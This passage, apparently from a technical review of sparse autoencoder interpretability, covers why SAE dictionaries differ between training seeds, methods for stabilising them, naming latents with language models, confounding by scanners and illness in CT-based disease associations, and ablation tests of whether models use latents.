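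Almost no pairs passed in the three controls. In the first, which matched trained latents to SAEs with random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed. In the second, Li shuffled the matches, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed. In the third, the second SAE was trained on surrogate data, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

The control with random directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because those pairs had almost no chance of passing. This follows from a formula that Li gives for the error at the layer where the SAE works, before the remaining layers run:

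error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. For given c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. By comparison, the best of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given direction.

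The same calculation shows that the usual decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 is loose, because two latents with that cosine have an error of at least 0.51 at this layer, even if they are active on exactly the same patches. Li also fitted thresholds for predicting the final result from the two cosines alone, and the best one for the decoder cosine was 0.96. Even a high decoder cosine is not enough by itself. When Li rearranged the encoder rows of an SAE and left its decoder unchanged, every latent kept a decoder cosine of 1 with its original, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

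A pair could fail just because the second SAE had split the latent into several. To check for this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to the first latent's contribution. This added only 41 to 62 passes per setting. Among pairs in which either cosine was 0.7 or lower, at most 11 passed this way, so these latents usually had no equivalent in the second SAE, even as a weighted sum.

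The error at the SAE's own layer predicted the final result well, with 23 to 34 wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for the two cosines. But it can miss differences that arise in later layers. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the SAE's layer, a clear pass, but 0.451 at the encoder's output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

A pooled embedding such as Merlin's comes at the end of the encoder, so no layers remain to run after removing a latent. The formula still applies because it needs only the two decoder directions and the activations on the same scans. A researcher could use it to compare each CT candidate with its matches from other seeds and find pairs of latents that have similar directions but are active in different patients.

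## Why dictionaries differ between seeds, and attempts to stabilise them

Training pushes an SAE towards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and many different dictionaries can achieve this equally well. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, says there are infinitely many and treats the dictionaries from different seeds as equally valid ways to break up the same vectors. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would always produce nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and signs of the latents. When an SAE isn't identifiable, its random starting weights help determine which dictionary it learns.

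### Several dictionaries for the same data

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the embeddings lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has three latents, of which two can be active at once. In run A, the latents point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point on the circle lies on or between two of these directions, so it is exactly a non-negative combination of those two. In run B, the latents point at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, and they work just as well.

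| Point on the circle | Activations in run A | Activations in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 on the 0° latent | 1 on the 60° latent, 1 on the 300° latent |
| 60° | 1 on the 0° latent, 1 on the 120° latent | 1 on the 60° latent |
| 90° | 0.58 on the 0° latent, 1.15 on the 120° latent | 1.15 on the 60° latent, 0.58 on the 180° latent |

Both runs reconstruct every point perfectly, with the same average total activation. But the closest directions in A and B are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so at the usual threshold of 0.7 no latent from run A recurs in run B, even though the latents of both runs span the same plane. The difference also affects comparisons between latents and labels. If the patients with some disease all lie at 0 degrees, run A represents them with one latent and run B with two.

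Some data rule out most of these dictionaries. Suppose each patient has exactly one of three findings, so the embeddings lie only at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If only one latent can be active at a time, only run A's dictionary reconstructs every embedding exactly, and run B's would leave 75 per cent of the squared length unexplained. If two can be active, run B's dictionary is also exact, so a TopK loss with K = 2 is the same for both. An L1 penalty favours run A's, because each patient's activations add up to 1 in run A and 2 in run B.

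Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 results fit this example. The share of unstable latents, those that reappear in at most 5 per cent of other runs, rose with K and was lowest with an L1 penalty.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
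| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of K, which leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, explained as much variance as TopK with K = 80 and had a third as many unstable latents. Otherwise, the more stable SAEs tended to reconstruct less accurately. The ranking of SAE types isn't settled. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) cites another study in which TopK SAEs were more consistent than those with an L1 penalty, and differing numbers of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

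Longer training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. With K = 64, it levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens. Latents in wider dictionaries are also less likely to recur across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8 per cent of latents in a 512-latent SAE had a match in another seed's dictionary, compared with 54.5 per cent in a 32,768-latent SAE.

Shapes like the circle also occur in real models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents continuous quantities such as age and temperature along smooth curves, and the days of the week in a cycle. An SAE can represent a curve with a few latents that together span the space containing the curve. It can also cover the curve in pieces, with each latent active on one stretch. The boundaries between pieces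 are arbitrary, so one run might have a latent for a slightly enlarged spleen and another for a very large one, while a second run divides the range elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues argue that much of the apparent instability comes from such equivalent choices, and that researchers should look for groups of latents instead of single ones.

### Unstable latents in recurring subspaces

If this explanation is right, unstable latents from different runs should occupy the same region of the embedding space even though their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by comparing the stable and unstable directions on effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions really fills. The effective rank was 0.80 to 0.81 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (about 620) for the stable latents and 0.59 to 0.65 (about 450 to 500) for the unstable ones.

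Part of this gap may reflect the sizes of the two sets. About 1,600 latents were unstable and 8,600 stable, and a smaller set of random directions also has a lower effective rank. The comparison between seeds is better evidence. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents accounted for nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as the second run's own main dimensions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run worked almost as well on other runs.

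The recurring region is still large, at 450 to 500 dimensions. A random direction would have about 60 per cent of its squared length inside it, so finding a candidate concept there reveals little about the concept. Each of these latents matters little to GPT-2's predictions, but together they may still describe something that every run finds.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data in which the explanation had to be true, using 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 were spread through the whole space and 20 were confined to a single plane. Across SAEs trained from different seeds, the reappearance probability was close to 1 for the 80 directions and about 0.25 for the 20 in the plane. This shows that a shared plane is enough to make latents unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues note that it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

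### Crowded latents recur more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with many close neighbours tended to be more stable. They had expected these latents to be less stable, as the two-dimensional example might suggest, because a crowded region offers many interchangeable directions.

One study trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the language model Pythia-70m from three seeds. It measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. With K = 64, crowding alone separated latents that recurred in both other runs from those that recurred in neither with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent was active. Combining crowding with five other statistics from the same run, including activity, raised the AUROC to 0.869.

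A latent in a crowded region could look stable by chance if a different direction nearby passed the 0.7 threshold. Lim and colleagues checked this by randomly rotating the second dictionary, which keeps its crowded regions but breaks any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest direction had a correlation of at most 0.03. Separate runs therefore seem to find the same individual latents in crowded regions.

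This is consistent with the finding about subspaces, because 1,600 latents can share a 450-dimensional subspace and still point in directions that are far apart. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that get many latents in every run, whereas isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights.

Measuring crowding requires only one SAE. A classifier fitted to Pythia-70m also predicted stability in Pythia-410m, with an AUROC of 0.819. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, which raised the score to 0.772. All of these tests used token vectors from language models, so a researcher with pooled embeddings should retrain a few SAEs to check that the relationship holds before relying on it.

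### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

Several groups have tried to make the dictionaries themselves more stable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie each direction to the data. They first group the embeddings into clusters with the k-means algorithm and compute the centre of each cluster. Each latent's direction d is then a weighted average of the m centres, plus a small correction:

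d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ + r

The weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the length of r can't exceed δ. These constraints keep each direction close to the region that contains real embeddings. On the image encoder DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The two SAEs explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.3 and 89.5 per cent.

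Brzozowski and Chung attribute this stability to the starting point. The archetypal SAE starts with each direction exactly at one cluster centre, and every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training. Ordinary SAEs start from different random directions in each run. To separate the effect of the archetypal formula from that of the starting point, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions. The table gives the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched latents from two runs.

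| SAE | Start | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | Variance explained, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | random | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK | cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts on Pythia-160m. The distance between runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed the runs' convergence.

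Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the measure of similarity. If all the embeddings lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, so do the cluster centres, and any two centres have a high cosine whatever they represent. The average cosine between different DINOv2 centres was 0.298, and it dropped to zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean embedding. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have prevented this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation in the public code.

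The critique tests DINOv2 only on photographs of rabbits and Pythia only at a single layer, but its main argument doesn't depend on the data. Anyone can make an SAE repeatable by fixing its seed, so agreement between runs is informative only if the runs could have learned different dictionaries. A researcher who starts a CT dictionary from cluster centres should repeat the clustering with a new seed for each run.

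The critique does not cover another result for archetypal SAEs, which concerns pooled embeddings. Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of 2,000 images, each image a collage of four objects such as gems, and gave the SAE as many latents as there were kinds of object. For each kind, they measured how accurately the best latent detected its presence. On DINOv2, accuracy averaged 94 per cent for archetypal SAEs and 81 per cent for TopK. The TopK result is poor, because always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the number of kinds. The advantage of archetypal SAEs may again come from starting at cluster centres, but Brzozowski and Chung did not test this here.

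### Solving for the activations of each input

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the SAE encoder for the differences between seeds, because it has to estimate all the activations in a single step and its errors distort the dictionary during training. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the non-negative activations that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. It then recalculates the non-zero activations without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage that L1 causes, and updates the dictionary with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

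Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two image encoders and two language models, using three widths, three levels of sparsity and three seeds. Between seeds, ConSDL's matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84, and its matched activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent higher than the average of the six SAEs, but only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than the best SAE on each measure. The improvement in activations is more useful for finding links with labels.

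One of their ablations shows that duplicate latents can make a dictionary look stable. On the image encoder CLIP, searching for the activations without the other two steps gave an average cosine of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But 9,270 of the ablation's 12,288 latents were near-duplicates of others, compared with only one for the full method. Copies of the same few directions are easy to match between runs, so researchers should remove duplicates before calculating stability.

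ConSDL needs more compute than an ordinary SAE, though this matters less for 15,331 scans than for hundreds of millions of tokens. It also produces narrower latents. An ordinary SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate ones for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. This splitting is a drawback for rare diseases. When a classifier could use five latents, ConSDL scored slightly below the best SAEs on all four models.

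### Smaller weights and pooled dictionaries

A simpler remedy adds a penalty on the SAE's squared weights, λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²), to the loss. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this on Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Among latents that remained in use, the fraction shared between seeds by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent.

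Most of the other latents died. With K = 40, the number in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents still rose, from fewer than 330 to about 600, so the smaller total doesn't fully explain the improvement. But latents in narrower dictionaries recur more across seeds anyway, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar latents, though they did not train one to check. The penalty might not help the CT study much, because its image SAE already had only 343 latents left.

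A researcher who has trained several SAEs can combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from all their runs, dropping any whose cosine similarity with one already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Even a modest number of source SAEs was enough. Descriptions of its latents scored slightly higher than those for the ordinary SAE (0.850 compared with 0.818), but it scored slightly lower on two tests of editing the model's behaviour.

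Some of the chosen latents became less stable during the brief training, which suggests that directions that seldom recur can still help reconstruction. The selection also favours stable latents by design. A stricter test would build two dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and compare them. For someone looking for rare disease signs, the bigger concern is that the method discards a latent that appears in one run out of ten, even if it represents a real sign that no other latent captures.

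### Does stability indicate meaning?

On artificial data, stable dictionaries tend to be correct. Choi and colleagues compared methods across 16 settings in which they knew the true directions, and agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of those directions. Because this comparison is between whole dictionaries, it doesn't show that the stable latents within one dictionary are the meaningful ones.

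Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examined single latents in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. For each of 35 known concepts, such as particular amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and binding sites, they found the latent that best detected it in each of 21 layers, which gave 735 latents. The rank correlation between a latent's stability and its F1 score was 0.51 overall, but only 0.09 to 0.19 within each type of concept.

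| Type of concept | Average F1 | Latents shared by all three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Which amino acid | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local shape, such as a helix | 0.67 | 16% |
| Function, such as a binding site | 0.21 | 15% |

Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from the amino acids, which are easy to detect and have stable latents. Among latents for protein function, stability barely predicts which ones detect their concept well.

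Stability looked more useful when a language model tested 141 latents by picking which of five protein fragments didn't fit. Of the 17 latents with a stability of at least 0.5, nine passed, compared with eight of the other 124. But the model was mostly recognising amino acids. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36 per cent of trials, compared with 34 per cent for the language model. Ranking latents by how consistently they fired on a single amino acid placed 12 of the 17 latents that passed in the top 17, while ranking by stability placed nine there. The amino-acid ranking needs only one SAE, although Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after seeing these results.

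The stability threshold also removed four of the five successful latents for functional sites. Three of them respond to places where a protein binds zinc, and the fourth responds to the amino acid histidine in a short sequence important to enzymes called kinases. The kinase latent fired on 9 of the 23 such sequences in the data, 114 times the rate expected for histidines in general. A shared subspace didn't explain why these latents were unstable. For the kinase latent and four zinc latents, including one that narrowly failed the language model's test, Jedryszek and Crook grouped latents with related activations and compared the groups between seeds. The overlap averaged 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for amino acid latents. The sample is small and they formed the groups in only one way, but the result is a reason not to assume that every unstable latent has an equivalent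 in the other runs.

A real concept can be unstable if it is rare, because a latent for it reduces the average error very little. Suppose a pattern shifts the embedding by a distance s along one direction in a share p of scans. Without a latent for the pattern, the best constant term leaves a mean squared error of p(1 − p)s², and a latent that is active on exactly those scans removes it. For a disease sign in 0.5 per cent of scans, the reduction is about 0.005s². One run may develop a latent for the sign while another uses its latents for patterns that reduce the error more. In the artificial data of Choi and colleagues, ordinary SAEs recovered fewer of the true directions when some were much rarer than others.

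The same formula suggests that a scanner artefact could be perfectly stable. If half the scans come from a scanner that shifts the embedding by the same distance s, a latent for the scanner reduces the error by 0.25s², about 50 times as much as the latent for the disease sign. Every run is therefore likely to learn it, and retraining won't expose it. In a milder parallel from Boltz-1, the latent that covered the most occurrences was stable for each of the 18 amino acids with several dedicated latents, yet SAEs find hundreds of amino acid latents even in a protein model with shuffled weights. To recognise a scanner latent, a researcher needs information that the SAE never received, such as a record of which machine produced each scan.

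## Names, confounders and interventions

The tests so far compare a latent's activations with labels, random dictionaries and other training runs. A finding such as "fluid in the abdomen precedes liver cancer" also requires evidence that the latent represents fluid, and separate evidence that the link isn't due to something else, such as a scarred liver or a particular scanner. Readers may also assume that the latent affects a model's predictions, or that the fluid causes the cancer, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

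### Naming a latent

Holland and colleagues named only the 397 latents with at least one significant association. For each one, they drew 20 cases at random from the top quarter of its positive activations, along with 20 in which it was inactive or nearly so. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the radiology reports or laboratory results for these 40 cases and asked for one sentence on what the active cases had in common. Without the inactive cases for comparison, the model might describe something typical of anyone who has an abdominal CT.

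They tested each description on 20 active and 20 inactive cases from new patients. The model was shown the cases in random order, was told that half were active, and sorted them using only the description. A latent counted as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75 per cent of the cases correctly. Picking 20 cases at random as the active ones would reach this threshold 0.2 per cent of the time.

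Among the report latents, 88.6 per cent passed at the original hospital, 76.6 per cent at the community hospital and 86.7 per cent at the Mayo Clinic. Only 52.5 per cent of the image latents passed. The language model had the reports but not the scans, so it could not describe a sign that radiologists don't write down. When radiologists looked at the scans for one unnamed latent, they found severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

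Holland and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the high-risk image latents capture something that reports don't consistently document. But a latent that responds to several unrelated things would also fail the test, and someone has to look at the scans to tell which explanation is right. Holland and colleagues write that when radiologists looked, many of the unnamed latents had an identifiable meaning, but they give no count.

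Passing the test is also a modest result. Suppose a description correctly sorts 75 per cent of active scans and 75 per cent of inactive ones, and the latent is active on 120 of 1,000 scans. The description then fits 90 of the 120 active scans and 220 of the 880 inactive ones, so the latent is active on only 29 per cent of the scans that fit the description. The test hides this problem because it used equal numbers of active and inactive cases.

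Some latents needed a name that combined several findings, such as "hypocalcaemia or neutrophilia" (low calcium or a high count of one type of white blood cell). The instructions to the language model allowed "and" and "or" in names. A name with "or" can pass the sorting test because each active case fits at least one half of the name, but the link with a disease may come entirely from one half. For laboratory latents, a researcher can check this by testing each measurement separately.

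The choice of examples also affects the name. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, fitted SAEs to summary-token embeddings of artificial faces, tumour tissue and satellite images, and showed the images themselves to a language model. They scored each name by how well the model predicted activations on new images from it, on a scale where guessing scores about 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. For tissue, the score was 63.6 when the model saw only the most strongly activating images, and 69.9 when it saw a random sample from the top 60 per cent of activations. A latent for pale staining, for example, may activate most strongly on slides with no tissue.

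They also compared different kinds of contrast images.

| Contrast images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random inactive images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images | 58.6–59.7 | 63.4–64.1 | 61.7–61.8 |
| Generated images that differ in the concept | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Holland and colleagues suggest comparing active cases with clinically similar inactive ones, to separate a sign from the illnesses that usually accompany it. For faces and satellite images, however, comparing with similar inactive images gave the worst names, which Meissen and colleagues attribute to a shortage of real images that differ in only one respect. A score based on ordinary inactive images may favour broad names over precise ones. Even correct names can score below 100. For facial attributes with known labels, the true names scored 88.2 because the directions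 representing the attributes were imperfect.

### How a scanner or general illness produces a convincing latent

A latent can have an accurate name and still be linked to an outcome through a confounder. General illness can link a latent for abdominal fluid, low blood protein or drains to dozens of later diagnoses. A hospital might also scan its emergency patients on one machine, and a latent for that machine would then predict the conditions those patients later develop. In pathology, a laboratory that handles advanced cancers may stain its slides darker than other laboratories do, so dark staining would be associated with relapse.

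Encoders preserve much of this information. Zare's classifiers told two EEG datasets apart perfectly, and they did just as well when the embeddings were reduced to 50 principal components and when the dataset sizes were balanced. With shuffled dataset labels, AUROCs were 0.488 to 0.506. Dataset identity was therefore in the main directions of variation, which an SAE has to represent to reconstruct the embeddings well.

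One dataset was Korean and the other Western, but Zare found that two Western datasets were also easy to tell apart for the encoder REVE. Another check ruled out mains-electricity noise and overall signal strength as the only explanations, but the result doesn't show that scanners or hospitals themselves cause the difference.

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the equipment better by using 8,141 pairs of aligned prostate tissue images, with one image in each pair from scanner A and the other from scanner B. They fitted an SAE with 3,840 latents to embeddings of image patches, averaged each latent over the patches, and trained a linear classifier on these averages to recognise the scanner. They then used the classifier's weights to rank the latents by how strongly each indicated scanner B.

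The images that most strongly activated the scanner-linked latents often showed the same tissue regions on both scanners, although some of these latents also responded to the background. A latent can therefore represent real tissue and still have higher activations on one scanner. Discarding every scanner-linked latent would also remove some biological information.

Witte and colleagues then set the top-ranked latents to zero and trained a classifier on scanner A's images to predict relapse within five years. They tested it on images from both scanners and on four variants of the scanner A images, which differed in tissue preparation or digitisation.

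| Input to the relapse classifier | AUROC, scanners A and B | AUROC, four unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 latents | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 latents set to zero | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 latents set to zero | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are small. On the two scanners, most of the improvement came from using the SAE itself, and masking 256 latents added only about 0.003. On the four unseen variants, masking 3,500 latents improved on the original embeddings by 0.0075 on average, but it did better on only three and was 0.019 worse on the fourth.

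It's also unclear whether the second gain came from removing scanner information. The latents were ranked from those most indicative of scanner B to those most indicative of scanner A, so masking the first 3,500 left the 340 most typical of scanner A. Comparing these with 340 randomly chosen latents would show whether the ranking mattered or a smaller classifier generalised better.

### Adjusting for measured confounders

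Shuffling labels within groups becomes impractical when there are many confounders. Holland and colleagues instead adjusted each of their 4,463 associations with double machine learning, which assumes that

logit P(Y = 1 | T, W) = θT + r(W)

Here Y is the later diagnosis, T is the latent's standardised activation and W is the set of confounders. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The function r can take any form, so the method allows for curved effects and interactions, such as a risk that rises with age only in smokers. The adjusted odds ratio for the latent is exp(θ).

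The method is called "double" because it makes two kinds of prediction from the confounders. One estimates r(W), the log odds of the diagnosis apart from the latent's contribution. The other predicts the latent's activation, and subtracting this prediction leaves the part of the activation that the confounders don't account for. The estimate of θ is the value at which the errors in predicting the diagnosis have no overall association with this leftover activation. If cirrhosis fully accounts for the fluid on a patient's scan, little activation is left over and the scan has little influence on the estimate.

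Holland and colleagues used ensembles of decision trees for both predictions. They divided the scans into five parts so that no model made predictions for scans used to fit it. The calculation is designed so that small errors in either prediction have little effect on θ.

The confounders for each association were age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol use and smoking, plus up to ten other latents with strong links to the same diagnosis. They did not include the scanner. The other hospitals presumably used different machines, so replication there gives some protection against scanner effects, but not if every hospital scans its sickest patients in a similar way.

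Choosing which latents to adjust for is difficult. When the tested latent represents cirrhosis, adjusting for abdominal fluid could remove a real effect, because cirrhosis may lead to later illness partly through the fluid. Adjusting for a second latent that represents nearly the same sign would also remove a real link. Holland and colleagues therefore excluded from the adjustment any latent whose absolute correlation with the tested latent was 0.35 or more. They describe this cut-off as a heuristic chosen by inspecting examples and acknowledge that the results were sensitive to it.

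A strong confounder has to be closely related to the latent it confounds, so the cut-off can exclude the confounders that matter most. This happened with the latent for an enlarged spleen. Its correlation with underlying liver disease was 0.46, so the automatic procedure didn't adjust for liver disease, and the link between an enlarged spleen and liver cancer remained in all four groups of patients. The link weakened in a separate analysis that adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings.

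After adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8 per cent) remained significant with an odds ratio above 1. At the Mayo Clinic, 643 of 3,109 (20.7 per cent) did. The proportion that remained significant varied widely between latents.

| Latent | Associations before | Associations after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged spleen (image) | 48 | 30 | 63% |
| Impaired bile flow (laboratory) | 87 | 49 | 56% |
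| Uncharacterised hepatobiliary pattern (image) | 96 | 52 | 54% |
| Low blood cell counts (laboratory) | 89 | 45 | 51% |
| Raised blood urea (laboratory) | 76 | 28 | 37% |
| Abdominal fluid (image) | 68 | 14 | 21% |
| Calcified heart arteries or valves (report) | 38 | 6 | 16% |

This pattern is medically plausible. Latents for fluid lost most of their links, as expected of signs of general illness, while the latent for raised blood urea kept 8 of its 11 links with kidney disease. Holland and colleagues say the fluid latent lost its links with liver disease because the adjustment included the report latent for cirrhosis. But their stated rule doesn't allow report latents as confounders for image latents, so it's unclear what the adjustment included.

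Adjustment is also less effective when the confounder is measured inaccurately. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have cirrhosis. It causes abdominal fluid in half of them, and 5 per cent of other patients also have fluid. Cirrhosis raises the risk of liver cancer from 1 to 10 per cent, and the fluid has no effect on that risk. Without adjustment, cancer is 3.8 times as common in patients with fluid as in those without. Now suppose a cirrhosis latent detects only 70 per cent of cirrhosis cases. Among patients in whom the latent is inactive, cancer is still 2.8 times as common in those with fluid, because they are more likely to have cirrhosis that the latent missed.

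The adjustment is also unreliable for rare diseases. Only 29 of the 15,331 training scans preceded a first diagnosis of liver or bile duct cancer, which is very few for fitting flexible models with up to 16 confounders. After adjustment, the odds ratio between liver cancer and the latent for a scarred liver and swollen veins rose from 2.45 to 4.07. The adjusted ratios in the other three groups of patients were 2.13, 1.79 and 1.68, so 4.07 is probably much too high.

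### Association with a concept and effect on a model

People often say that a model "uses" a latent. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means removing the latent's contribution and measuring how the model's output changes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares ablation with a more common test, enrichment, in four SAEs trained on Pythia language models. Enrichment measures how much more frequent a particular token, such as a word or part of a word, is right after the latent fires than in the text overall. A latent passed if the token was more than four times as frequent.

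The researchers ran the enrichment test on four kinds of artificial latent in each SAE: a random direction, a scrambled latent, a noisy copy and a latent that almost never fired. All 16 failed, as they should. They then took the 150 most enriched real latents from each SAE and ablated them on new text. They counted a latent as supported if removing it harmed predictions of its token significantly more than other predictions. For comparison, they ablated other latents that fired about as often and as strongly but were linked to different tokens.

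Ablation supported a specific effect for 45 per cent of the 405 latents with enough data, compared with 0.5 per cent of the matched controls. Enrichment is therefore good evidence that a latent may have a specific effect, but more than half of the latents that passed the enrichment test did not show one. Rejecting all 16 artificial latents did not reveal this problem, because none of them resembled a latent that has a real association with a token but little influence on its prediction.

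Some of the failures could be due to an insensitive ablation test. The researchers checked this by running the test on directions constructed to influence each token. In the two SAEs from the larger model, even these directions often failed, so a negative result there means little. In the two from the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of the constructed directions but only 40 per cent of the real latents, so low sensitivity is unlikely to explain most of the failures there, although a real latent may have a weaker effect than a direction chosen for its influence. The researchers also tried switching latents on where they were normally inactive, and 70 per cent of latents passed at least one of the two tests.

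Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that better observational scores can't close this gap in general. Suppose a model turns an activation vector h into an output F(h), and all the observed vectors lie in a flat region that doesn't fill the space, like a sheet of paper in a room. A second model adds a term to F that is zero everywhere on the sheet and grows with distance from it. The two models give the same output for every observed input, so every correlation, p-value and classifier weight is the same for both.

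An intervention that moves a vector off the sheet affects the two models differently. The extra term can have any size and either sign, so the observations are compatible with any effect.

In a simpler example, two coordinates are always equal in the data, and the model uses only the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate alone does not affect it. Something similar could happen if fluid in the abdomen and fluid around the lungs nearly always occurred together and a risk model used only one of them.

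The sheet argument applies directly to the experiments of Guo and colleagues, which compared at most 11 similar prompts at a time in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A collection of 15,331 scans could fill all 2,048 dimensions of Merlin's embeddings, in which case the argument would no longer apply in this form. But if two signs rarely occur apart, the data still contain little information about the effect of changing only one.

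Anyone with access to the model's weights can calculate the effect of a small change from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. Across four language models, gradients correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for linear classifiers fitted to the activations. The classifiers scored below 50 per cent partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong, and many latents never fired at the final token, the only position the classifiers read. The gradients' predictions failed for most latents when the change was five times the latent's largest normal activation.

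### Intervening on a pooled embedding

No encoder layers run after a pooled embedding, so the only later step is often a classifier the researcher has trained. If the classifier is linear with weights w, removing a latent with direction d and activation a lowers the predicted log odds by a(w·d). For example, if a = 2 and w·d = 0.4, the log odds fall by 0.8 and the predicted odds fall by 55 per cent.

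This follows from the weights without any experiment, and the classifier learned those weights from the same kind of association that the researcher is trying to explain. The ablation therefore shows how much the classifier relies on the latent, but adds no independent evidence about the disease. Witte and colleagues tested something different by training a new relapse classifier after removing latents. If performance holds up, the remaining latents can replace the removed ones, but the original classifier may still have relied heavily on the removed latents.

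Changing the input gives more information about what a latent responds to. To study their uncharacterised hepatobiliary pattern, Holland and colleagues replaced 36-millimetre cubes in 15 CT scans with the scan's average brightness and recorded how far the latent's activation fell. It fell most for cubes in the spleen, liver, duodenum, and the veins that drain the spleen and intestines. This shows where the pattern is but not what it is. Scans altered this way are also unlike anything in Merlin's training, so some of the fall may come from the alteration itself.

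Meissen and colleagues generated contrast images by moving an embedding along a latent's direction and using an image generator to turn the result back into a picture. This gave the best names for faces, where a concept such as glasses can be added or removed while the rest stays the same, and the worst for tumour tissue, where a concept such as densely packed cells affects the whole image. The pictures also depend on what the generator has learned, so if two signs usually occur together, the generator may change both.

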